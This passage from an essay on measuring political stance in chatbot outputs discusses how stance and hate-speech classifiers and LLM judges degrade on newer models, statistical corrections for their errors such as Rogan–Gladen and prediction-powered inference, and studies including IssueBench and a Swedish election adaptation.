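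This is a good result, because the annotators' own labels correlated with one another at only 0.71. With 168 answers, the 95% interval for the classifier's correlation runs from about 0.56 to 0.74, so it may have done as well as the annotators. Sheng and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.69 for GPT-2, but that figure compares averages over groups of sentences, which smooths out individual mistakes, so we can't tell from it whether the classifier got worse on the new model.

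A correlation also misses errors that all go in one direction. A classifier that labelled many of DialoGPT's neutral answers negative and many of its positive ones neutral could still have a high correlation, while making the chatbot look much harsher than it is. This would have little effect on Sheng and colleagues' comparison of DialoGPT's answers about Black and White names, as long as the shift was the same for both, but it would make a comparison between DialoGPT and GPT-2 misleading.

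Later work on hate speech covers models that differ much more. Hate speech is a narrower matter than political opinion, but a classifier again has to recognise the attitude a text expresses, here towards a group of people. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HateBench*, labelled 11,016 texts from six language models by hand, many of them written in response to "jailbreak" prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They removed the refusals and ran eight existing classifiers on the remaining 7,838. These are the macro F1 scores of three classifiers on four of the models, with the annotators' agreement for comparison:

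| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Vicuna | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (Google) | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Moderation (OpenAI) | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| TweetHate | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Annotators' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.61 |

Some of the low scores on OPT, an older model, probably come from the texts themselves, since people disagreed about them too. Disagreement doesn't explain the drop on GPT-4, because the annotators agreed on its texts as much as on GPT-3.5's. Shen and colleagues found that 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective labelled 82% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts correctly but only 46% of GPT-4's.

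At that rate, Perspective would wrongly mark about 390 of GPT-4's 726 harmless texts as hateful, more than the 321 texts that GPT-4 wrote that were hateful. For GPT-3.5, it would wrongly mark about 80 texts, compared with 1,079 hateful ones. A ranking based on these labels would make GPT-4 look far more hateful than it was, but would barely affect GPT-3.5. A stance classifier could make a similar mistake if it had learned to treat bluntness as a sign of opposition and a new model wrote bluntly.

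The damage depends on the classifier. TweetHate lost almost nothing on GPT-4, although it scored lower than Moderation on GPT-3.5.

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on the same human-labelled texts and found the gap again. Perspective scored 0.93 on GPT-3.5's texts and 0.61 on GPT-4's. They also prompted GPT-5-mini to judge the texts, and it disagreed with the human labels on 6% of GPT-3.5's, 17% of GPT-4's and 29% of OPT's, most often by calling a harmless text hateful.

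The researchers could not run the whole test on two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS. Neither model produced hateful texts, even with jailbreak prompts, so there was no way to test whether a classifier would recognise hate speech in their style. Opinion studies can have the same problem. If a new model gives balanced answers to nearly everything, a random sample of its responses contains too few clear stances to test how well the classifier recognises them.

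### Measuring a judge's shelf life

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, define measures for this kind of ageing. They fine-tuned language models as judges to compare two answers to the same question and pick the correct one. The questions came from a set of difficult maths problems and from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Weaker models such as Gemma 2 9B stood in for older models, and stronger ones such as Llama 3.3 70B for newer models. The weaker models answered 17–26% of the maths problems correctly, and the stronger ones 42–50%.

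A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the correct answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three models in three ways each on the maths data, and two of the models on MMLU-Pro. The table gives the average results over all the trained judges, calculated from the paper's full list of scores. Unless stated otherwise, the test questions were new to the judge:

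| Measure | Difference in accuracy | Maths, points | MMLU-Pro, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | Judge trained on older responses: newer responses minus older ones | −3.6 | −0.9 |
| RefreshAdvantage | On newer responses: judge trained on newer ones minus judge trained on older ones | +4.1 | +2.7 |
| BackCompatibility | On older responses: the same two judges | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| CompatibilityShift | Judge trained on newer responses: older responses minus newer ones | −1.6 | −1.0 |
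| QuestionGen | New questions minus questions used in training | −4.9 | −2.8 |

The negative FutureProof values mostly reflect that the newer response pairs were harder to judge. Before any training, the three models were already 3.5 points worse on average at judging newer maths responses than older ones, almost exactly the drop after training. Singh and colleagues instead take the negative values as a sign that judges trained on older responses don't generalise to newer ones.

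RefreshAdvantage is the better measure, because both judges face the same responses. It was positive for every judge, so training on newer responses did help. The gain on maths depended on the training method. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of correct judgements, which is closest to how researchers train stance classifiers, gained only 0.3 to 2.0 points. The two methods that also taught the judge to avoid incorrect judgements gained 4.0 to 7.6. (The paper's text gives the 7.6 to the largest model, but its full scores show that it belongs to a smaller one, Ministral 8B.)

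New questions reduced the judges' performance slightly more than an outdated training set did. Before training, the models' scores on the two sets of maths questions differed by only 0.3 points, so most of the 4.9-point drop comes from what the judges learned about particular questions. Faulborn and colleagues' test reused the training statements, so it would not detect such a drop. A classifier applied to a newer model's outputs on new issues could lose accuracy from both changes.

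### How far the comparison with opinions reaches

These judges decided which of two answers was correct, not what opinion an answer expressed. Correctness becomes harder to judge as models improve, because the remaining mistakes are subtler. Singh and colleagues also kept only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, which concentrates the test on problems near the limit of its ability. Opinion questions can't be selected this way. A newer chatbot might state its position more clearly than an older one and be easier to classify, or it might hedge more and be harder. Work on stance classifiers can therefore use the study's definitions, but not its figures for the size of the drops.

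*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four fine-tuned judges of answer quality on tasks other than the one each was trained for. One of them, Prometheus, was trained to score single answers. On its own test, its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference scores, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. When it had to choose the better of two answers on another judge's test, its accuracy was 25%, compared with 82% for the judge trained on that format and 84% for GPT-4. Scoring the two answers separately and comparing the scores raised Prometheus's accuracy to 54%. Judges trained on pairs also did badly when they had to score single answers, with correlations of about 0.4.

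Changing the instructions hardly affected accuracy. Auto-J, a judge trained on both formats, was 87.4% accurate at recognising toxic text with instructions written for that purpose and 87.7% with its usual instructions. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned these general language models into classifiers for one task. Stance classifiers are meant to do only one task, so the result is less damaging for opinion studies than for general judges. But a researcher who wants to add a "refusal" class to a trained classifier, or redefine "neutral", needs new labelled examples because explaining the change in words isn't enough.

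Two of their other tests are closer to conditions an opinion study might face. The first used conversations of several turns. The four judges, all trained on single answers, were right 49–55% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 67% of the time. An opinion study that moves from single questions to whole conversations could see a similar loss. The second test paired a correct answer with an incorrect one that looked better, for instance because it was longer or more fluent. The four judges chose correctly only 17–47% of the time, which is worse than chance, while GPT-4 did so 64–77% of the time. The judges had evidently learned to favor polished answers. There is no reason for a stance classifier to do the same, but it can learn to rely on other habits of style in the model outputs it was trained on, and those habits may indicate a different stance in a new model's writing.

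All these judges date from 2023 and are based on small open models. Judges based on stronger models may generalise better, but these failed because they were trained on a single format, and a classifier trained that way today would have the same problem.

### Retraining on fresh responses

One remedy is to label responses from the new model and train a new classifier that includes them. A cheaper one is continual training, which means taking the existing classifier and training it a little further on the new responses. Singh and colleagues compared the two on maths, using one training method for all three judges. These are the average accuracies on new questions:

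| Training responses | Tested on older responses | Tested on newer responses |
|---|---|---|
| Older only | 54.8% | 51.4% |
| Newer only | 54.4% | 56.6% |
| Older, then newer | 54.1% | 52.7% |

Training from scratch on newer responses scored better than continual training on both newer and older responses. It gained 5.2 points on newer responses and lost 0.4 on older ones, while continual training gained 1.3 and lost 0.7. Singh and colleagues nevertheless describe continual training as the more balanced option. The comparison isn't quite even, because the continually trained judges went through the newer responses once, while the judges trained from scratch went through them three times. More continual training might have narrowed the gap, or it might have reduced accuracy on older responses further.

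A third option is to train on the old and new examples together, as Liscio and colleagues did with their moral classifiers. Labeling accounts for nearly all the cost of a small stance classifier, so a researcher who already has the old labels can include them at almost no extra cost.

As with a new topic, the first labels are best used to test whether the classifier needs retraining. Labelling 100 responses from a new model costs about $100 and is enough to measure an accuracy of 85% to within about seven percentage points. A sample of that size would reveal a failure as large as Perspective's on GPT-4, but not a loss of three or four points like those in Singh and colleagues' study.

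Retraining also creates a problem for studies that follow models over time. If one version of a classifier scored last year's models and another scores this year's, a difference between the years may come from the classifier. Researchers can solve this by keeping the old responses and rescoring them with the new version. BackCompatibility is the measure to check here, because it shows whether the new version scores the old models' responses as well as the previous one did. Keeping the responses is particularly important for commercial models, because a company may withdraw a model before researchers can collect more responses from it.

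## How classification errors change the opinion score

Accuracy and F1 measure how many of a classifier's labels are right, but the error in an opinion score also depends on whether the wrong labels cancel out. If a classifier labels ten opposing responses "for" and ten supportive ones "against", the score doesn't change. If all twenty errors go in the same direction, the score shifts, even though F1 may be almost the same.

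### Two classes

Suppose every response is either for or against the rent cap. *Sensitivity* is then the classifier's recall for supportive responses, and *specificity* is its recall for opposing ones. If *p* is the true share of supportive responses, the share *q* that the classifier labels "for" consists of the supportive responses it gets right and the opposing ones it gets wrong:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

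If the true share is 70% and both rates are 0.9, *q* is 0.63 + 0.03, or 66%. The macro F1 is 0.89, which most researchers would consider good, but the score is four percentage points too low because the classifier mislabels more supportive responses than opposing ones.

Solving for *p* gives a correction:

p = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is 0.56 ÷ 0.80, or 70%. Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers.

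The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a useless one. If the classifier has the same error rates on two evaluated models, its errors multiply the true difference between them by J. With J at 0.8, true shares of 70% and 50% become 66% and 50%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16 but the order stays the same.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by J also magnifies random error. Suppose a researcher estimates the two rates from 150 supportive and 150 opposing hand-labelled responses. Even with an unlimited number of classifier labels, the corrected 70% has a margin of error of 4.6 points. Hand-labelling 300 randomly chosen responses and not using the classifier would give a margin of 5.2 points, which is hardly worse. Lee and colleagues' formulas imply that hand labels alone are more precise if sensitivity and specificity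 are equal and below about 0.85. Lee and colleagues tested how well seven language models could judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and none was accurate enough to beat hand labels.

### When the errors differ between models

*Differential error* is classification error that differs between the groups being compared. It can create a gap where none exists. In this example, half of each model's responses support the cap:

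| | Sensitivity | Specificity | True share for | Measured share for | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% | 50% | 0.90 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 50% | 57.5% | 0.87 |

The models appear 7.5 points apart, a gap that is hard to predict from the two F1 scores. A gap can appear even when the F1 scores are identical. If the rates were 0.95 and 0.85 for one model and 0.85 and 0.95 for the other, the classifier would have 90% accuracy and the same macro F1 on both, but the measured shares would be 55% and 45%.

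Collecting more responses doesn't correct the classifier's tendency to favour one label. A larger sample reduces only the random variation between responses. The false gap of 7.5 points has a margin of error of 4.4 points with 1,000 responses per model and 0.4 points with 100,000, so the larger sample makes the researcher more certain of the same wrong result.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where classification errors reversed the order of two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known solutions, and a third model, Mistral Large, judged whether each answer was correct. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's labels put it 12.7 points behind, with a 95% interval from 7.9 to 17.3. A second judge put it 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones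 when the answers were Gemma's. Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Judging biology answers is a different task from judging stance, so these figures don't show how large the problem is in opinion studies.

### Several classes

Opinion studies usually need a neutral class as well, which turns the two rates into a table of rates called a confusion matrix. Each column of the matrix *M* covers one true stance, and its entries are the shares of those responses that receive each label. If *p* is now the list of true shares and *q* the list of measured ones, then

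q = M × p, so p = M⁻¹ × q

Inverting the matrix amounts to solving one equation per class. For the invented rent-cap classifier from the first section, which recognised only 2 of 10 neutral responses, the equation for the neutral label is:

share labelled neutral = 0.013 × against + 0.067 × for + 0.20 × neutral

Suppose the researcher runs this classifier on a model that gives many more neutral answers than the one in the original test:

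| | Against | For | Neutral | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | −0.10 |
| Classifier's labels | 57.9% | 33.5% | 8.5% | −0.24 |

The classifier mislabels most of the neutral answers and makes the lean against the cap look more than twice as large as it is. Inverting the matrix recovers the true shares exactly only if the rates in it are exact, and those in the neutral column were estimated from just ten responses. If the classifier had recognised three of those ten, labelling one fewer "against", the corrected neutral share would be 19% instead of 30%. If it had recognised only one, with one more labelled "against", the corrected share would be 75%. This correction therefore needs many more hand-labelled examples of the rarest class than a test of overall accuracy does.

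Lee and colleagues ran a simulation with six ordered classes and a judge that tended to err towards the middle of the scale. Of 1,000 items, 250 belonged to the class just above the middle, but the judge put 312 there on average. The correction reduced this estimate to 265 but raised the standard error from 2 to 12. They suggest reducing the number of error rates to estimate by merging rare classes or assuming that the judge confuses only neighbouring ones.

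### Error rates from another model or topic

Hand labels are expensive, so it would save money to measure the classifier's error rates once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the new responses contain a very different share of supportive ones, as long as the error rates for responses with a given true stance stay the same. That condition fails if, for example, one model states its support bluntly and another hedges it. The earlier results on new topics, languages and prompt styles give many reasons to expect such failures.

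When the condition fails, the correction can increase the error. Applying Model A's rates to Model B's measured 57.5% gives (0.575 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or 59.4%, so the false gap grows from 7.5 to 9.4 points. This happens because dividing by J, here 0.80, enlarges any difference between the measured scores, including one caused by mismatched error rates. In Fiedler's biology test, J was so low that using one set of error rates for both models increased Gemma's apparent deficit from 12.7 points to 33. Using each model's own rates removed the false certainty but left an interval from −63 to +53 points.

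Checking whether the error rates differ between models doesn't fully solve the problem, because a small calibration sample can miss a difference large enough to distort a close comparison. On maths questions, Fiedler found no statistically significant difference in J between two models whose true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval excluded zero.

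### Prediction-powered inference

A different approach measures the average error directly, without estimating a rate for each class. In *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, a researcher averages the classifier's labels over all responses and then adds the average error found in a random hand-labelled sample. For an opinion score, "for" can count as 1, neutral as 0 and "against" as −1. With *N* responses that only the classifier has labelled and *n* that people have labelled too, the estimate is:

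corrected score = average classifier label over the N responses + average of (human label − classifier label) over the n responses

Suppose the classifier's labels average 0.20 over 100,000 responses. In a random sample of 300 others, the human labels average 0.12 and the classifier's labels 0.18, so the average error is −0.06 and the corrected score is 0.14. The variance of this estimate is:

variance = (spread of the errors)² ÷ n + (spread of the classifier's labels)² ÷ N

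If the labels have a spread (standard deviation) of 0.9 and the errors a spread of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.029, nearly all of it from the 300 hand labels. The errors would have that spread if, for instance, a quarter of the labels were off by one step, equally often in each direction. The average of the 300 hand labels alone has a standard error of 0.9 ÷ √300, or 0.052. So the result is 0.14 ± 0.06 with the classifier and 0.12 ± 0.10 without it. Matching the classifier's margin with hand labels alone would take about 970 labels, so at the earlier estimate of $1 per response, the classifier saves about $670.

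Comparing two models requires a labeled sample from each. With 300 labels per model and the same spreads, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of 0.08, and reducing it to 0.05 takes nearly 800 labels per model. The gaps between chatbots are often about this size.

The estimate is right on average however bad the classifier is, because the hand-labeled sample measures the classifier's error. A bad classifier only makes the interval wider. If its errors vary more than the hand labels do, the estimate is less precise than one from the hand labels alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the classifier's labels less weight when they are less informative. PPI++ was the most dependable method in Fiedler's tests. It put Gemma ahead in biology, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, and three of its four intervals did not contain the true value.

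The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **A random sample:** the hand-labelled responses must come from the same collection as the rest. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and half of a model's responses are supportive. If the error comes from a sample in which only a quarter are, the corrected share is 40% instead of 50%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would get this case right.
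- **Separate training data:** like any gold standard, the hand-labelled sample must stay out of the classifier's training.
- **Correct human labels:** the method moves the score towards the annotators' judgement, including any political lean they share.
- **Independent responses:** the simple variance formula treats each response as separate evidence, but ten answers to the same prompt are partly repetitions. Resampling whole prompts or issues, instead of single responses, gives a more honest margin.

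The method can also correct the error caused by discarding low-confidence responses. The researcher counts each discarded response as 0 instead of leaving it out, and draws the hand-labelled sample from all responses. The average error then includes the effect of the discards.

### Design-based supervised learning

*Design-based supervised learning* extends the same idea to uneven samples and to regression. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each response's label with an adjusted value:

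adjusted value = predicted label + (R ÷ π) × (human label − predicted label)

*R* is 1 if a person labelled the response and 0 otherwise, and *π* is the probability that the researcher selects it for labelling. For most responses, the adjusted value is the prediction. If the researcher hand-labels one response in a hundred, and the prediction is 1 where the human label is 0, the adjusted value is 1 + 100 × (0 − 1), or −99. That value makes no sense as a label for one response, but the response also represents 99 others that nobody checked, so the average over the whole collection is correct.

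Because *π* can vary, a researcher could label one essay in a hundred but one chat reply in twenty, and weight each correction to match its sampling rate. The researcher can then use the adjusted values in a regression that compares models while accounting for topic and prompt style. The predictions come from a second model trained on the human labels, the classifier's labels and any other useful information about the text. To keep training and correction separate, the researcher divides the responses into groups and predicts the labels in each group with a model trained on the other groups.

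The main requirement is that *π* is known and above zero for every response. A study can easily meet this requirement if all the responses exist before labelling starts, but cannot meet it if it later adds a model and samples none of that model's responses for labelling.

Egami and colleagues tried the method on 17 labelling tasks with labels from Flan-UL2, a language model that is now long out of date. They estimated how common each class was, using 100 human labels. These are three of the tasks:

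| Task | Accuracy of the model's labels | Average error in the share, uncorrected | 95% intervals containing the truth, uncorrected | The same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.0 points | 0.6% | 96% |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.0 points | 67% | 94% |
| Power | 61% | 26.6 points | 0% | 95% |

The misinformation labels were more accurate than the emotion labels but distorted the share over four times as much, although the two tasks aren't strictly comparable because the emotion figures are averages over six classes. After correction, the average error was at most 0.1 points in all three tasks. The typical error was only slightly lower than with the 100 human labels alone, falling from 5.0 to 4.3 points for misinformation and from 5.0 to 4.9 for power, because labels this inaccurate add little information.

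### How often the conclusions change

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often classification errors lead to a wrong conclusion. They had 18 language models label the texts from 37 social-science tasks, including stance and ideology, with several prompts each, and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Comparing the opinions of two chatbots is the same kind of test. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one reached with human labels.

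The risk of a wrong conclusion was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, although the paper's closing recommendations give 27% and 47%. These figures average the risk when the human labels show no difference and the risk when they show one. GPT-4o found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%. Even when GPT-4o got the direction right, its estimate of the size of the difference was off by 40% on average.

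High F1 scores reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but didn't remove it. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt with an F1 of 0.93 still had a risk of 50%. Agreement between the human annotators didn't predict the risk at all. Wrong conclusions were most common when the p-value was close to 0.05, where changing a few labels can move it across the threshold.

A researcher who chose the model and prompt after seeing the results could produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, and could reverse 68% of the real differences. Some false positives would occur by chance with around a hundred combinations of model and prompt per task, but a researcher limited to the seven best models could still produce a false difference for 70% of the hypotheses with no real difference. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the model and prompt in advance, or by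 reporting the results of every combination they tried.

All 18 models are now outdated, so the exact risk estimates are too. The test is also strict, because a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a changed conclusion. Baumann and colleagues left out texts on which annotators disagreed, and the risk could be higher or lower with those texts included. They argue that trained classifiers carry the same risk, though classifiers give researchers fewer choices to manipulate than prompts do.

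They also tested corrections, including design-based supervised learning. Mixing human and machine labels without correction gave false positives in 30–38% of cases. The corrections brought this down to about the level of human labels alone, and one reached the intended 5% with 100 human labels. But the corrections also missed more real differences, with a miss rate up to 60 percentage points higher than that of the uncorrected mixture. On average, 1,000 human labels alone did better than any combination with machine labels, with a risk of about 20%. Egami and colleagues had found a modest advantage for combining the two, so it is uncertain how much machine labels add after correction. Both studies found that uncorrected machine labels give unreliable results.

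### Corrections in studies of model opinions

Such corrections appear to be rare in research on model opinions. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label social-science texts and found only four that explicitly mentioned the risk of false conclusions in later analysis. Opinion studies typically report how well the classifier agrees with people, then calculate the score from its uncorrected labels. Chalkidis, for example, averages the judges' majority labels after leaving out refusals. Refusals made up 5% of answers to template prompts and 2% of answers to model-written prompts.

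*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* calculates a stance score from the documents labelled as supporting or opposing a policy. The labels had an average precision of 77%, so about 23 of every 100 of these documents were mislabelled. Suppose those 23 are really neutral and the other 77 have a true score of 0.40. The measured score is 0.31 if the errors are split evenly between the two sides, but it could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.54 depending on the split, which the average precision doesn't show.

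*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study outside opinion research, corrected for classification errors with little extra work. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar, and estimated the model's sensitivity at 0.87 and its specificity at 0.97 from 164 hand-labelled pairs. It then applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to the results for 65,704 pairs, noting that this assumes constant error rates. If the model called 5% of the pairs similar, the corrected share would be only about 2%, because the model would have been wrong about most of the 5%.

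Opinion studies often already have the human labels needed to correct the score, but not always from the right sample. Röttger and colleagues labelled 500 responses for *IssueBench* in a pilot study, so those labels can be used to measure the judge's errors on the pilot responses but not on the final ones. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) checked its judges on 100 responses from a single experimental condition, chosen because the judges disagreed most there. It reports a correlation of 0.63 between the judges' scores and the human ratings, but correcting the opinion score requires the average difference between the two, and that difference would apply only to the one condition.

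Because Faulborn and colleagues drew their 264 test responses at random from the full collection, they could use prediction-powered inference without any new labels. If the classifier's errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin of error would be about 0.06 for all eleven models together. For a single model, with an average of 24 labelled responses, it would be about 0.20, which is too wide to rank most of the models.

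## Using a prompted language model instead

Most recent studies prompt a language model with written instructions instead of training a classifier. Training would take a thousand or more human labels on top of the few hundred needed to correct an opinion score. A researcher who prompts a model can also add a class for refusals just by rewriting the instructions. A gold standard is still necessary, because the wording of an instruction doesn't show how accurately a model will follow it.

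### One judge for 26 million responses

Röttger and colleagues' *IssueBench*, published in its final version in April 2026, measures which side a model takes when a user asks for help with writing. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as a request for a blog post about the issue, from 1.77 million opening prompts in five collections of real chatbot conversations. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative wording ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"), and combining each wording with each template gives 2.49 million prompts. For their experiments they used 1,000 of the templates and collected almost 26 million responses from ten models. One person spending two minutes on each response would need more than 400 years of full-time work to label them all.

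The judge gives each response one of six labels: only pro, mostly pro, neutral or ambivalent, mostly con, only con, or refusal. "Mostly" means the response overwhelmingly favours one side but briefly mentions the other. For the gold standard, two of the researchers labelled 500 responses from a pilot study and disagreed on 14 (2.8%), giving a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97. They attribute this high agreement to the clear guidelines, which some of the annotators had helped to write. Other teams may not agree as closely, since Lim and Röttger's trained annotators reached only 0.77 in English with these labels.

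Röttger and colleagues then tested 13 models as judges, each with eight versions of the instructions, and later added four newer models. These are the lowest and highest macro F1 scores of seven of them across the eight versions:

| Judge | Worst instructions | Best instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (added later) | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| ChatGPT-4o-latest (added later) | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (added later) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
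| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

They chose Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the original 13. Its macro F1 rises to 0.88 if "only" and "mostly" are merged. Picking the best of 104 combinations on the same 500 responses could have made the winner look better than it was, so the lead author labelled another 900 responses from the final collection, 90 from each evaluated model. The judge did as well on these:

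| Label | F1, 500 pilot responses | F1, 900 final responses |
|---|---|---|
| Only pro | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Mostly pro | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Neutral or ambivalent | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Mostly con | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Only con | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Refusal | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Macro F1 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The judge mislabelled 113 of the 500 pilot responses, far more than the 14 on which the two people disagreed, so ambiguous texts explain few of its errors. It confused "only" with "mostly" on the same side in 58 cases, confused a neutral response with a one-sided one in 50, and swapped the sides in three.

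Röttger and colleagues also published the full table of errors, which is enough to calculate how the errors affect an opinion score. On the 900 final responses, the share for minus the share against is 0.03 by the human labels and 0.04 by the judge's. The difference of 0.01 has a margin of error of about 0.02, so the errors very nearly cancel out. The check is much weaker for a single model, where 90 responses give a margin of about 0.07, and it is almost useless for single issues, which have an average of four labelled responses each.

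The judge's errors don't cancel out for hedged responses. It labelled 207 of the 900 responses "mostly pro" where the lead author found 167, and 155 "mostly con" where the lead author found 170. It therefore overcounts hedged responses in favour of something. This matters for the paper's finding that GPT-4o-mini usually hedged on 77 of the 212 issues when told to write positively and on 86 when told to write negatively, because the true gap may be wider.

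The winning instructions, as printed in the paper, mistakenly describe a typical "mostly con" response as a core example of label 2, which is "mostly pro". The judge evidently applied the intended definition, because it labelled none of the 56 "mostly con" responses in the pilot sample "mostly pro", and 3 of 170 in the final sample. A trained classifier wouldn't have had this problem, but it would have learned any similar mistake in its training labels.

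### What IssueBench found

All ten models, which include versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3, are now out of date. When the prompts were worded neutrally, at least half of each model's responses had the same label on 156 to 180 of the 212 issues. GPT-4o-mini reached that level on 180 issues and took a side on 111 of them. Many of these are unsurprising, since 25 of the issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies. GPT-4o-mini was nearly always neutral about the ethics of abortion but consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and of cutting carbon emissions, on which Americans are divided.

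The models usually followed an instruction to take a side. When asked to, GPT-4o-mini wrote mainly positive texts on 167 issues and mainly negative texts on 197. The stronger a model's default stance, the harder it was to get the opposite one.

The models were also very similar. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between any two was below 0.03, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. The clearest differences were on Chinese politics. Qwen and DeepSeek were more favourable to China's political system and often neutral about its internet restrictions.

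For 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American users of iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote on political questions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the models' average distance was 0.27 from Democratic voters and 0.77 from Republican voters. The judge is unlikely to have caused a gap this large. The gap could depend more on which issues matched those on iSideWith and on who chooses to vote there.

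Röttger and colleagues found afterwards that 250 templates with one response each would have given nearly the same results, at about a twentieth of the cost.

### Six chatbots before the Swedish election

For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues adapted *IssueBench* in the summer of 2026 to the Swedish election of 13 September. They took most of their 107 policy proposals from online voting guides, which also record each party's position, and combined them with 77 translated templates in three wordings. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3, produced 146,350 usable responses to 148,302 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled all of these responses with the six *IssueBench* labels.

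The human check was unfinished in the preliminary draft of September 2026. The researchers had set aside 540 responses for two people to label but had no results, so nobody yet knew how accurate the judge was in Swedish. Lim and Röttger had found that the same judge did about equally well in English and Chinese, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it is accurate in Swedish. Chalmers University of Technology's announcement, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), does not mention the check.

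A judge's tendency to label Grok's texts "pro" too readily doesn't seem to explain some of the results. On a scale from −2 to 2, Grok scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the other five models averaged 0.83. On repealing Sweden's gender recognition law, Grok scored 1.92 and the others averaged 0.79. That tendency would have raised both of Grok's scores, but Grok scored lower than the others on the first proposal and higher on the second, which is the conservative direction in both cases.

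The finding that GPT gave neutral answers on 77 of 107 proposals is less certain, because it depends on the distinction between "neutral" and "mostly", where the *IssueBench* judge made many of its mistakes.

Even an accurate judge would not solve the problem with the wording of the study's prompts. The draft's example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", and a model can't argue against the euro without ignoring the request. No model wrote mainly against any of the 107 proposals, although these include both adopting the euro and leaving the European Union. Bruinsma and colleagues acknowledge that the wording and selection of the proposals may explain this.

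This also weakens the claim about the political middle. A model that writes in support of whatever it is asked about will support proposals from both the left and the right, and so end up at a similar distance from every party. The Social Democrats were the closest party to each of the six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

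### ChatGPT with and without memory

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), a study by Princeton researchers, uses judges in a way that depends less on their accuracy. It reports preliminary results from 160 American ChatGPT users in five states, collected in the four days before the November 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension sent the same election questions from each participant's own account four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off.

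Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated the partisan slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The models received the four answers to a question together, in random order and without labels showing which had used memory. Because ChatGPT's answers also vary by chance, the study then compared the differences between answers with and without memory to the differences between answers from the same setting.

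Memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average, and the extra difference in slant between the two settings was about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The judges found a direct recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

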